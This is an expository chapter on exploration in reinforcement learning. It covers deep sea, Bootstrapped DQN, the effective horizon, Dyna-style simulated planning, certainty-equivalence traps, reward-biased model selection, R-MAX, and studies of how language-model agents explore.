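A greedy agent with simulated lookahead will therefore explore only if something also makes an unknown chest more attractive than a chest known to be worth zero. The optimistic agent's model does this by treating an unknown chest as if it held treasure. An agent could also count the benefit to later episodes. Opening the chest once loses 0.01 on average, but there is an even chance that the agent can then earn 0.99 in every later episode.

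### Deep exploration and randomised value functions

Osband and colleagues call exploration *deep* when the agent considers both what an action will reveal immediately and what it will allow the agent to learn later. Such an agent may accept a series of small losses even when it expects to learn nothing until the end.

Their method, *randomised value functions*, makes this computationally practical in large problems. The agent keeps a range of value functions that fit its experience so far, instead of a single value estimate for each action. It draws one at the start of each episode and acts greedily on it until the episode ends. In deep sea, the chest's value averages to zero, but each draw sets it to either 1 or $-1$. The agent heads for the chest when the value is 1, which happens in half the draws.

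The agent has to keep the same draw for the whole episode. Suppose it knew what every button did but made a new draw before each move. It would need to draw treasure 50 times in a row to reach the chest, which has a probability of $2^{-50}$, the same as if it moved at random. With one draw per episode, the probability is one half.

Osband and colleagues proved that for a version that stores its values in a table, regret averaged over a range of possible environments grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The bound does not grow exponentially with episode length.

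Bootstrapped DQN, the method in the 2016 paper, applies the same idea to neural networks. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The bootstrapped version gives the network several outputs, or *heads*, each with its own value estimates, and one randomly chosen head controls each episode. No head has to start out with the right plan. If a head happens to overrate an untried move at the furthest cell the agent has reached, its updates carry that high value back toward the start, just as the reward spread back through Murphy's three-state column. The next time that head is in control, it leads the agent to that move. In tests on chains of increasing length, Bootstrapped DQN was the only one of four variants that still learned well on long chains. The three that failed included one that picked a new head at every step.

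In Bootstrapped DQN, the high estimates for untried moves come from the random starting weights, which Osband and colleagues warn will not be enough in every problem. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, tested an agent without such a source on a version of deep sea in which the chest always holds treasure. The agent was a neural network that knew nothing about the grid's layout and randomly reweighted its past experience. On a 20 by 20 grid, it never found the treasure in ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, because all of its experience was unrewarded and no reweighting could make an unvisited cell look good.

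Vashishtha then mixed invented steps with random positive rewards into the agent's experience. The agent now solved the task in all ten runs, after about 600 episodes on average, compared with about 5,200 for an improved form of Bootstrapped DQN. Standard DQN also failed in every run, as expected, since random moves would need about a million episodes on average at this size. On a 50 by 50 grid, Vashishtha's method took about 1,900 episodes. That is far fewer than the roughly $10^{15}$ that random moves would need, but still nearly 40 times as many as an agent would need if it knew the layout.

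*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed all rewards from the grid and measured only how much of it each agent visited. Bootstrapped DQN fully covered grids of size 30 and 35, but not larger ones.

Language models can also explore by sampling a guess and committing to it. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divided this work among three copies of a model. The first proposes a specific hypothesis about the environment that fits what the agent knows, and the second acts as if that hypothesis were true for a whole episode. The third updates a written summary of what is known and what is still uncertain. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden word.

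This agent explored much better than earlier designs that left exploration to the model. In one environment with random transitions, its regret grew linearly when it used GPT-4o, but was close to the classic algorithm's when it used o1-mini, an early reasoning model. It still did worse in larger random environments, which Arumugam and Griffiths attribute to the models' poor planning.

### When random exploration is enough

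Deep sea is designed to make random exploration fail, but many common benchmarks are not. Osband, Blundell and colleagues note that in many Atari games even small rewards are a sign that the player is on the right track, and suggest that this may explain why dithering does so well there. They add that dithering would be hopeless if a game gave a small reward for dying. Across 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% sooner on average than DQN, but its best scores were roughly the same.

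Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how common such easy cases are. They took 155 deterministic environments from popular benchmarks (67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid mazes), limited the length of some, and listed every state and transition so that they could calculate the exact value of any policy, including one that always acts at random. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at every step, the action that would earn the highest average total reward if it acted at random from then on.

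To turn this into a measure of difficulty, they defined a simple algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"), which builds its plan one move at a time. From its current position it tries every possible sequence of $k$ moves, follows each with $m$ runs of random play to the end of the episode, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first move of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next position. If $A$ is the number of actions and $m_k$ is the smallest number of runs that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy, the *effective horizon* is

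$$H = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

GORP needs $T^2 A^H$ steps of experience, where $T$ is the length of an episode. The worst case for any algorithm grows with $A^T$, so a problem is much easier than the worst case if $H$ is much smaller than $T$.

The effective horizon separates delay from the other causes of difficulty. Suppose an agent has two actions and earns 1 for each correct move before its first mistake, but receives the total only at the end of the episode. A correct first move followed by random play earns nearly 2 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. A few random runs are enough to tell them apart, so the effective horizon is short no matter how late the reward arrives. Now suppose the agent earns nothing unless it makes 50 correct moves in a row. A correct first move followed by random play then succeeds with probability $2^{-49}$, and the effective horizon is about as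 long as the episode. Random exploration can therefore work with a delayed reward as long as partial progress raises the average return.

Deep sea is slightly worse than the second case, because partial progress lowers the average return. With $N = 50$ and treasure in the chest, moving right and then playing at random returns about $-0.0004$, compared with 0 for moving left. Moving right looks better only once the agent searches every sequence of 44 moves before playing at random. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, by contrast, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula for a game of that size gives about $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but DQN and PPO, another common algorithm that explores at random, both solve Freeway in under 1.5 million.

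Across the 155 environments, the effective horizon predicted fairly well how much experience PPO and DQN needed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual experience was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, about the same as the correlation between the two algorithms' results (0.77). PPO found the best policy in 80 of the 104 environments where acting greedily on random-play values is optimal, but in only 15 of the other 51.

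These shares may overstate how often random exploration works in general. Researchers tend to adopt benchmarks on which existing algorithms make some progress, so the collection probably contains few problems like deep sea. The effective horizon is also hard to use for prediction because calculating it requires a complete map of the environment. It also does not account for generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

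In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same environments by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on random-play values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. The team also built SQIRL, an algorithm that explores only at random and then looks at most five steps ahead when calculating values. It solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and solved none that both of the others failed to solve. This suggests that all three depend on much the same property of the environment, although SQIRL needed more tuning.

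### Language-model agents

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly explores by dithering. The model writes several attempts at a task, with some randomness in its choice of words, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the chance of a correct solution this way falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain. It falls much more slowly than in deep sea, because a pretrained model already favours sensible steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 50 succeeds about 8% of the time.

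When every attempt fails, though, training has no success to reinforce. Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, observed this in models that zoom in on large images to find tiny details. Early in standard training, Qwen3-VL-8B failed every attempt on 38% of problems. In most of the failures they examined, the model gave up or answered too soon. They changed the training so that after a wrong answer the model kept its record of where it had looked and had to zoom in somewhere else. The share of problems with no successful attempt fell to 23%. Final accuracy on the hardest test images was 66%, compared with 50% after standard training and 59% when the model was given extra attempts from scratch. Keeping the record lets the model build on what it has already ruled out instead of repeating the early steps.

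In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents explore when they have no task. They placed agents in three text environments: a household (ALFWorld), a set of science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game with hidden recipes (TextCraft). They prompted the agents to find out as much as they could within 100 steps. For each environment, they used the game's internal data to list checkpoints, such as rooms, objects and things the agent can do with them. *Exploration checkpoint coverage* is the share of these checkpoints that the agent reaches, observes or successfully tries out.

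The table shows average coverage in the three environments. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the success rate of a separate Qwen3-4B agent that read the explorer's notes before attempting tasks, which shows whether the notes were useful.

| Explorer | Coverage | Effect of its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on task reward | 12.6% | −1.2 |
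| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task reward | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on task reward alone made both Qwen models explore less. For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the drop came from the science and crafting environments, while its coverage of the household environment hardly changed. The models explored less partly because trained agents stop early. In one bedroom, a model trained only on task reward looked around once, typed "done", and wrote in its summary that it still needed to explore. The small models' notes made the second agent perform slightly worse, so a little exploration can be less useful than none.

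Ye and colleagues then mixed exploration into the training, with one exploration run for every five task runs. They rewarded each exploration run with an amount equal to its coverage. This training should raise coverage, so task success is the better test. With Qwen3-4B, average success rose from 73.9% after task-only training to 77.2% after mixed training, even when the agent went straight to the task. When it explored first, success rose to 79.5%, while the task-only model gained nothing from exploring first. A model trained only on exploration averaged just 48.7% when it went straight to the task.

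In failed runs, the mixed training also cut the share of repeated actions from 63% to 25%, and agents recovered from about 20% of their errors instead of none. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same tendency to repeat plausible but useless actions, and counters it with a training penalty for steps that reveal nothing new.

Claude Opus 4.5's result shows that not all language models have this deficit. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, so stronger models from 2026 can probably also explore such environments thoroughly when asked. The study doesn't show whether they would do so unasked, because its agents were told to explore, faced no penalty for exploring, and had no competing task. The checkpoints also gave them frequent new information, whereas an agent on the diagonal in deep sea sees only button labels until the last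 cell. If stronger models still have a weakness, it is more likely to appear when a model has a task with a familiar solution and must decide for itself to take several penalized steps toward an uncertain alternative.

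## How simulated steps raise the value of an untried path

In deep sea, the agent does not know whether the chest is worth reaching. Many agents face an easier problem, where they have found a reward and a route to it, but a shorter route may exist. A greedy agent will not look for one because its estimate for every untried turn is still 0. An agent whose model predicts where those turns lead can calculate better estimates before it takes any of them.

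### A shortcut found by calculation

Suppose an agent on a grid reaches its goal by going up three squares, right three, down three, and then right once more. Only the last move gives a reward, which is 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The route takes ten steps, so "up" from the start is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The last square before the goal, three squares to the right of the start, is worth 1 because the agent earns the reward on its next move. The agent has never gone right from the start, so its estimate for that move is 0, as are its estimates for the two squares in between.

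If nothing blocks the row, the agent can reach the goal by going right four times. It has never seen the middle squares, but it has gone right four times on its usual route and moved one square each time. Suppose its model predicts that "right" moves it one square everywhere. If the agent simulates going right three times from the start, it ends on the square before the goal, and that square already has a value. The agent then applies the Q-learning update to the three simulated moves, starting with the last, as if they were real. With a learning rate of 1, the estimates change as follows.

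| Simulated move | Predicted result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the second middle square | Last square before the goal, worth 1 | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ |
| Right from the first middle square | Second middle square, worth 0.9 | $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ |
| Right from the start | First middle square, worth 0.81 | $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ |

The estimated value of going right from the start is now 0.729, compared with 0.39 for going up, so the greedy agent goes right, using the same rule for choosing actions as before.

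The simulation has to be long enough to reach a square that the agent already values. A simulation of one or two steps would end on a square worth 0 and leave the estimate for the turn unchanged. Danihelka points out that, in general, correctly predicting the next state gives a greedy agent no reason to go there unless that state already has a higher value. The model did not need to predict any reward, because the reward entered the calculation through the last square's stored value.

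The order of the updates also matters. If the agent updated the start square first and the last square last, it would need three passes, just as the reward in Murphy's column took three episodes to reach state 1. A lower learning rate means more passes. At 0.1, the rate in the maze experiment from *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, the estimate for "right" overtakes the one for "up" on the 26th backward pass. All of these passes take computing time but no real steps.

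### A wall refutes the prediction

Suppose a wall stands just to the right of the start. The agent tries to go right, stays where it is and gets no reward. The update for this real step sets the estimate for "right" to 0.9 times the best value at the start square. That value is the mistaken 0.729 itself, so the estimate drops only to 0.656, still well above the 0.39 for "up". An agent that learned only from real steps would have to push against the wall six times before "right" looked no better than "up".

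Simulation shortens this process. After one bump, the model predicts that "right" from the start leads back to the start, and the agent can repeat the update without moving. The estimate settles at $0.9 \times 0.39 \approx 0.35$, the correct value of wasting one step and then taking the usual route. The agent loses one real step by making this mistake, whereas an actual shortcut would have saved six in every episode.

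If the agent also simulates moves elsewhere on the grid, it next finds a predicted route of six steps: up once, right three times, down once and right into the goal. That route is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ at the start, so the agent tests it. It keeps testing the best predicted route until it finds one that works. The agent corrects the model's mistake only because the mistake was optimistic. If the model had wrongly predicted a wall, the agent would have had no reason to check.

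### Dyna

*Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presents Dyna, a family of designs whose central idea is to update values from simulated steps as if they had happened. Dyna-Q, the agent from the textbook maze, belongs to this family. Sutton's summary of the same work, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes the basic loop. On each pass, the agent takes either a real step from its current state or a simulated step from any state. It updates the model only after a real step.

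Sutton calls this "relaxation planning". Each simulated step is a search only one move deep. Because the agent stores the results, a long series of these steps produces the same values as a deep search. In the worked example, three one-step updates produced the same values as a search three moves deep.

In one experiment, Sutton stopped two agents halfway through their second trip through a maze. The agent without simulation had learned only the final step into the goal. The other, which took 100 simulated steps for each real one, had already learned good moves for much of the maze.

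In another experiment, he blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one elsewhere. The agents' models still contained the short path, so the agents kept heading for it and found it closed. Both Q-learning versions of Dyna found the longer path after about 800 steps. This is the wall example on a larger scale, and it shows that correcting an outdated model can take many real steps.

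*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes Dyna as the template for many modern model-based methods, points out that one real transition can support many simulated updates. An agent that stores simulated results may therefore reinforce a wrong value many times if its model contains a wrong transition.

Dyna can carry value back along an untried path, but the early versions did not predict that an untried action would lead anywhere new. Basic Dyna-Q never simulates untried actions. Sutton's Dyna-Q+, the agent that found the shortcut in the changing maze, does simulate them, but its model assumes that an untried action leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. In the worked example, this is like predicting a wall to the right of the start, so the estimate for "right" would be 0.35 and the agent would stay on its usual route.

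Dyna-Q+ therefore relies on a bonus for neglected actions. Its updates replace the reward $r$ with $r + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Simulation carries this bonus back to earlier states, so the agent may walk a long way to test a neglected action. In the worked example, the bonus for going right would have to exceed about 0.039 to change the agent's choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and ignoring bonuses elsewhere, that would take about 1,500 steps. The bonus would grow just as fast for an untried move that led away from the goal. Sutton found that the extra testing slightly lowered the agent's rate of reward before the shortcut opened. He also noted that Dyna-Q+ eventually does worse than the version without a bonus if the environment never changes.

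The early versions were also limited by their use of tables, which have no entry for a state the agent has not visited. In *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2008) described states by lists of features and used linear functions of those features for both the values and the model. Such a model gives a prediction for any state with a feature description, visited or not. They proved that, under natural conditions, the values converge to the same solution whichever states the agent chooses to simulate. The proof does not show whether the model's predictions for unvisited states are correct.

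### Danihelka's model of untried actions

Danihelka started from a practical problem with optimism. An agent that gives every untried action a high initial value will try every action in every state, so it would never finish exploring an environment without boundaries. Simulation lets the agent pick out the few paths worth trying in the real environment.

His model combines two predictors. The first records how often each outcome followed each action in each state, and makes no prediction for actions the agent has not tried there. The second stores how each action most recently changed the number that represents the state, and predicts the same change in every state. It assumes that new transitions bring no extra reward. It also ignores attempts that left the state unchanged, so hitting a wall does not alter its predictions. The model uses the second predictor only when the first has no observations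 for that state and action.

In the worked example, the agent has no observation of going right from the starting square, so the combined model predicts that it will move one square. After the agent bumps into a wall, the model uses the observation for that square but still predicts that "right" works everywhere else. The agent therefore learns about walls one at a time, by running into them on the way to somewhere that looks promising.

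Danihelka tested two ways of running the simulation. In *trajectory sampling*, the agent starts from its current state, takes random actions in the model up to a maximum depth, and updates the values of the simulated moves in reverse order. It does this ten times for each real step. With four actions, one random trajectory in 64 begins with three moves to the right, so an agent running ten trajectories from the start square would find the example's shortcut about 15% of the time. It gets another chance each time it visits that square, and because it keeps the updated values, later trajectories can build on earlier ones.

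The other way works backwards from known values and does not depend on luck. In *prioritized sweeping*, whenever a state's value changes, the agent updates the actions that lead into that state, taking the largest changes first. The usual version covers only transitions the agent has observed. Danihelka extended it to unexplored states. The extended version uses the most recent effects to suggest which states could lead into a given one, then uses recorded observations to rule out those that do not. In the example, the sweep would begin at the last square before the goal and work left along the row to the start. It stops when the changes fall below a threshold.

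### The test on a 3,277-state grid

Danihelka used a grid world that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) had included in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*. Simulation can reduce the number of real steps an agent needs when it only spreads known values. In the survey, Q-learning took 531,000 real steps to converge, Dyna took 62,000, and prioritized sweeping took 28,000. But Dyna performed nearly six times as many updates as Q-learning, and prioritized sweeping about twice as many. The agents had a reason to explore because all three methods optimistically treated any unvisited state as if it were a goal, not because of the simulation.

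In Danihelka's experiment, the agent always started in the top right corner, and he supplied a 217-step route to the goal. The shortest route took 203 steps. The supplied route showed where the reward was, so the model did not have to predict rewards. He also recommends that such a route use every action at least once, so that the model has a record of what each one does.

The comparison agent began with an estimate of 1 for every action in every state. The simulating agents began with $10^{-32}$, which is far too low to attract them to untried actions. Starting at exactly 0 could leave an agent stuck, because an action that led nowhere would keep its estimate of 0 and look no worse than an untried one. The starting estimate still has to be tiny because the discounted values in such a large grid are tiny too. The paper gives no discount factor, but at 0.9 the reward would be worth only about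 $10^{-10}$ at the start of the supplied route.

All the agents found the shortest route. The table shows how much real exploration each one did before settling on it.

| Method | Real steps | States visited | State-action pairs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic initial values | 19,673 | 3,201 | 12,797 |
| Trajectory sampling, depth 3 | 2,830 | 523 | 902 |
| Trajectory sampling, depth 6 | 4,967 | 932 | 1,864 |
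| Trajectory sampling, depth 12 | 5,291 | 1,695 | 3,668 |
| Sweeping of unexplored states | 6,372 | 1,580 | 3,536 |

The optimistic agent tried all but seven of the 12,804 actions available in the states it visited. The simulating agents tried about two of the four actions in each state, visited far fewer states, and needed between a seventh and a third as many real steps as the optimistic agent. The fastest finished in 2,830 steps, about as many as 13 trips along the supplied route.

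The shallowest sampling needed the least computation partly because it considered the fewest alternatives. It could miss a shortcut through a wide unexplored area, so Danihelka doesn't guarantee that trajectory sampling will find the best route. He does claim that sweeping finds every promising path in the model, but how well this holds in the real environment depends on the model's accuracy.

The result comes from one deterministic maze. Each method has a single figure with no measure of variation, even though trajectory sampling depends on random choices. The model also suits the task unusually well, because moving right on a grid has the same effect everywhere except at walls. The simulating agents had this knowledge built in and the comparison agent did not, so the experiment measures the combined benefit of the knowledge and the simulation. Without the supplied route, the agents would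 also have had no known reward to carry back. Danihelka leaves open how an agent could learn a suitably optimistic model in other environments.

### Storing values or searching afresh

Dyna stores the results of its simulations, but an agent can also use them once and discard them. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes the two approaches. In *background planning*, the agent keeps improving a stored set of values, often for states far from its current one, and looks up the best action when it needs to move. In *decision-time planning*, it runs the model forward from its current state, picks one action, usually discards the values it calculated, and starts again after the next move. Chess programs mostly use decision-time planning.

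Decision-time planning usually implies an explicit world model, though *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a definition that does not require one. Danihelka's trajectory sampling combines features of decision-time and background planning, because it starts from the agent's current state but stores the results.

Either approach would find the shortcut in the worked example. A decision-time planner at the start square would simulate three moves to the right, calculate a value of 0.729 and go right. It would not have stored that value, so it would have nothing to unlearn after hitting the wall. However, it considers only paths that begin at its current square. If it searched only five moves ahead, it would never consider a promising turn 20 squares off its usual route. Background planning would spread the turn's high value back across those 20 squares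 and lead the agent to it.

Alver and Precup analysed when each approach does better. In their simplest comparison, a decision-time agent makes one round of improvements to a given policy, while a Dyna-style agent plans until it has the best policy for its model. If the model ranks the two resulting policies in the same order as the real environment does, the Dyna-style agent does at least as well. If the model ranks them in the opposite order, the decision-time agent does at least as well, because the Dyna-style agent has optimised its policy further against a misleading model. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions.

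In Alver and Precup's experiments, classical background planning did better than classical decision-time planning. With modern methods, decision-time planning did as well or better, both during learning and on new tasks. Alver and Precup attribute this partly to improved search and to the agents' ability to keep improving their policies at test time. They also point out that modern decision-time agents update their stored values only from real experience, which keeps the model's errors out of those values.

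Broekens (2005), in *Internal Simulation of Behavior Has an Adaptive Advantage*, tested a very small amount of decision-time planning. The paper takes up a hypothesis from cognitive science that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. Before each real move, an agent in a grid world simulated one step ahead, let the results influence its choice, and then restored its earlier values, so simulation could bias a decision without changing what the agent had learned.

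One of Broekens's three tasks resembles deep sea in that the payoff is delayed. The agent had to cross a roadblock with a reward of −0.5 to reach food worth 1.75. Broekens compared agents that simulated nothing, only the most promising outcome, the better half of the outcomes they expected, or all of them. Each agent had 255 trials per task, and he repeated every experiment 15 times. With few exceptions, simulating everything was either among the best strategies or no different from the others. He explains that an agent that simulates only the most promising option can miss a bad-looking step that leads to something good. The difference was clearest in the roadblock task when the agents gradually forgot weakly supported experience. In one such setting, learning almost broke down without simulation, while the agent that simulated everything kept improving. In another, simulating only the better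 half worked best, which Broekens could not explain.

In earlier experiments with the same design, the agent estimated what would happen next from how often one event had followed another. When it counted simulated events as well as real ones, its behaviour no longer fitted its environment, probably because the simulations had distorted those frequencies. Broekens therefore switched this counting off during simulation. Dyna avoids the same problem by updating its model only after real steps.

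These agents could simulate only events that had followed the same perceptions before. They perceived just the squares around them, so they could use experience from one place to predict what would happen in another that looked the same. They could not simulate the outcome of an action they had never tried in any place that looked the same.

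## What the model must assume about untried actions

Broekens's model could not make predictions about actions the agent had never tried. A model that can make them helps only if the prediction for an untried action is attractive enough to change the agent's choice. Since the agent has little or no data on that action, the prediction rests on an assumption, and some assumptions discourage exploration.

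### Four models of one maze

In the grid from the worked example, the goal lies four squares to the right of the start. The agent has learned a ten-step detour worth 0.39, which begins by going up, and it has never gone right or down from the start square. Suppose four greedy agents share this experience and differ only in what their models predict for untried actions.

| Model | Prediction for an untried action | Value of "right" | Value of "down" | Greedy choice |
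|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | 0 | 0 | Up |
| Generalising | The same effect as elsewhere | 0.73 | 0.59 | Right |
| Optimistic | Straight into the goal | 1 | 1 | Any untried action |
| Pessimistic | No movement and no reward | 0.35 | 0.35 | Up |

With the silent model, the planner cannot simulate the untried actions, so they keep their starting value of 0. The pessimistic model does predict their outcomes, but it leads the agent to the same choice. Even if the row to the goal is open, both agents will keep taking the detour forever.

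The optimistic model gives its agent a reason to explore but no guidance on which way to go, because "down" looks as good as "right". The generalising model distinguishes between them, predicting four steps to the goal by going right and six by going down.

Generalisation draws an agent to untried actions only when its experience elsewhere was good. Suppose three-quarters of its earlier attempts to go right hit a wall, so the model gives every untried "right" a one-in-four chance of working each time. Going right from the start is then worth about 0.37, slightly less than the detour, and the agent stays on its usual route. Danihelka's model avoided this because it left out moves that hit a wall, which made it optimistic as well as general.

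### How a model and its policy confirm each other

An agent that learns a model usually fits it to the data and then plans as if the best fit were true. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. It tends to leave the agent with a model that is too pessimistic, even though it seems to favor neither optimism nor pessimism.

Suppose the agent in the maze considers only two models, one in which the row is open and one in which a wall blocks it. Both predict the same results for the detour, so taking the detour never shows the agent which model is right. If the agent starts with the blocked model, its best policy is to take the detour. The results then match the model's predictions, so the agent never has a reason to change its model or its policy.

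Researchers in adaptive control, the study of how to steer a system while learning how it behaves, worked this out in the 1970s. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) recount the history in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. In 1974 Mandl proved that the best-fitting model converges to the true one if any two candidate models disagree about every action in every state. Whatever the agent does, it can then tell the candidates apart from its data. The condition is so strict that even a two-armed bandit violates it, because two models can agree about one arm and disagree about the other.

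Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, showed what happens without Mandl's condition when there are finitely many candidates. Write $p$ for the true transition probabilities, $\hat p$ for the model on which the agent settles, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy it follows under that model. Then

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat\pi(s)) = p(s' \mid s, \hat\pi(s)) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

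The model is right about the actions the agent takes but may be wrong about all the others. Control theorists call this *closed-loop identification* because the agent identifies the system only as it behaves under the agent's own control.

The direction of the remaining error follows in one line. Let $J(\pi, p)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ in a world with transition probabilities $p$, and let $J^*(p)$ be the highest average that any policy can reach there. Then

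$$J^*(\hat p) = J(\hat\pi, \hat p) = J(\hat\pi, p) \le J^*(p)$$

The first equality holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat p$. The second holds because the model is right about what happens when the agent follows $\hat\pi$. The inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ can't do better in the real world than the best policy. So the model's estimate of how much reward the agent could get may be too low, but it can never be too high. If it were too high, the agent would have tried for the extra reward and discovered the mistake. The decoys that Slivkins and colleagues found in bandits are models of this kind.

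The trap also occurs outside small grids. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, note that in the linear systems with random noise that engineers use to describe machines, the estimate has a positive probability of settling on a false value. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, consider a seller who sets each price using the current estimate of how demand responds to price, then updates the estimate from the sales. With positive probability, the estimate settles on a wrong value at which further sales give no information about the right one.

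Keskin and Zeevi prove that a changing market gets the seller out of this if the true value drifts steadily and quickly enough away from the uninformative point, but that fluctuations in the value are not enough. They also prove that the seller can escape without deliberate experiments by basing each estimate on a suitably chosen window of recent data.

### Tilting the model towards reward

If the best-fitting model can only err on the low side, an agent can correct for this by leaning the other way. Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, built controllers on this principle. At time $t$, the agent chooses its model by the rule

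$$p_t = \arg\max_{q} \Big\{ \alpha(t)\, J^*(q) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k<t} \log q(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k) \Big\}$$

and then follows the best policy for $p_t$. The sum measures how well model $q$ fits the data. The other term favours models in which the agent could earn more, with weight $\alpha(t)$. In the maze, the data cannot separate the open row from the blocked one, so any positive weight settles the matter in favour of the open row. The agent goes right and finds out.

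The weight has to shrink towards zero, but more slowly than $1/t$. In the two-armed bandit from earlier, for example, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B succeeds with probability 0.9 under the good model or 0.2 under the poor one. If B fails on its first trial, that failure is eight times as likely under the poor model, which gives the poor model a lead of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ in total fit. The lead doesn't change while the agent plays only A. The best achievable reward per round is 0.9 under the good model and 0.5 under the poor one, so the reward term favours the good model by $0.4 \times t\,\alpha(t)$ on the same scale.

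With $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$, this comes to $0.4\sqrt{t}$, which passes 2.08 at about round 28, and the agent then goes back to B. If B is the good arm, a few successes are enough to show it. If B is poor, each further trial adds about 1.36 to the evidence against it, and the agent tests it only about 30 times in 10,000 rounds. With $\alpha(t) = 1/t$, the reward term would stay at 0.4 and the agent would never return to B. With a constant weight of 0.1, the agent would keep testing a poor B in about 3% of rounds forever.

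Campi and Kumar give the general reason why a mild tilt is enough when there are finitely many candidates. In the linear systems they discuss, a wrong model can fit the data better than the true one by only a limited amount, so a tilt that grows without limit eventually outweighs that advantage. If a model is wrong about the actions the agent actually takes, its fit gets worse relative to the true model's with every step. The tilt must grow more slowly than this gap, or the agent would ignore its data.

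Kumar and Becker proved that their controllers earn the same long-run average reward as an agent that knew the true probabilities from the start. Mete and colleagues later showed that the regret of such a method grows only with the logarithm of time. The method did better in their simulations than UCRL2, which applies upper confidence bounds to tasks with many states, and Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs.

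### Optimism by default

A simpler approach is to start with an optimistic model. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) initially assumes that every action in every state returns the highest possible reward. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model. It keeps each optimistic entry until it has tried that action in that state a set number of times, then replaces the entry with what it observed, so a single unlucky result does not stop it from trying the action again. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent reaches a near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

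R-MAX needs no separate exploration rule because planning carries the high value of a distant untried action back to the agent's current state. The optimistic agent in deep sea works the same way.

But once R-MAX has enough data on an action, it never checks that action again. In the textbook maze with the late shortcut, an R-MAX agent that had tested the right end while it was closed would have recorded a wall there and missed the gap that opened later.

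Dyna-Q+ did find the gap, because its optimistic bonus for an action rises again for as long as the agent leaves that action untried. The extra testing can help even before anything changes. In the experiment with the blocked path, Dyna-Q+ was ahead of Dyna-Q before the path closed, probably because wider testing led it to the short path sooner. Explaining this early lead is a student exercise in *Worksheet 9* (2019).

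Mobile robots often use optimism about terrain instead of about rewards. *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* describes a robot that has its goal's location but only a partial map. The robot assumes that unknown terrain is passable, which roboticists call the *freespace assumption*. It always plans the shortest path under this assumption, adds obstacles to its map as it observes them, and plans again. This exploration is more selective than R-MAX's, because the robot enters unknown terrain only if it might lie on a short path to the goal.

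Such a robot can still waste a lot of effort. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* shows that the method has good performance guarantees on grids and some other restricted maps, but that its worst-case performance is not optimal in general.

### Why trial corrects optimistic errors

All these methods rely on the fact that an agent can discover an optimistic error by acting on it, whereas a pessimistic error keeps the agent from trying the action that would correct it, as the wall in the worked example showed.

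The agent in *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) describes its world by objects and the relations between them. It sets itself goals that it has never achieved, such as holding a particular block, and uses the model it is still learning to plan how to reach them. In one illustration, a robot plans to pick up a blue object and fails because a purple one is in the way. From this failure and its earlier data, the robot learns that it can pick up an object only if nothing is on top of it.

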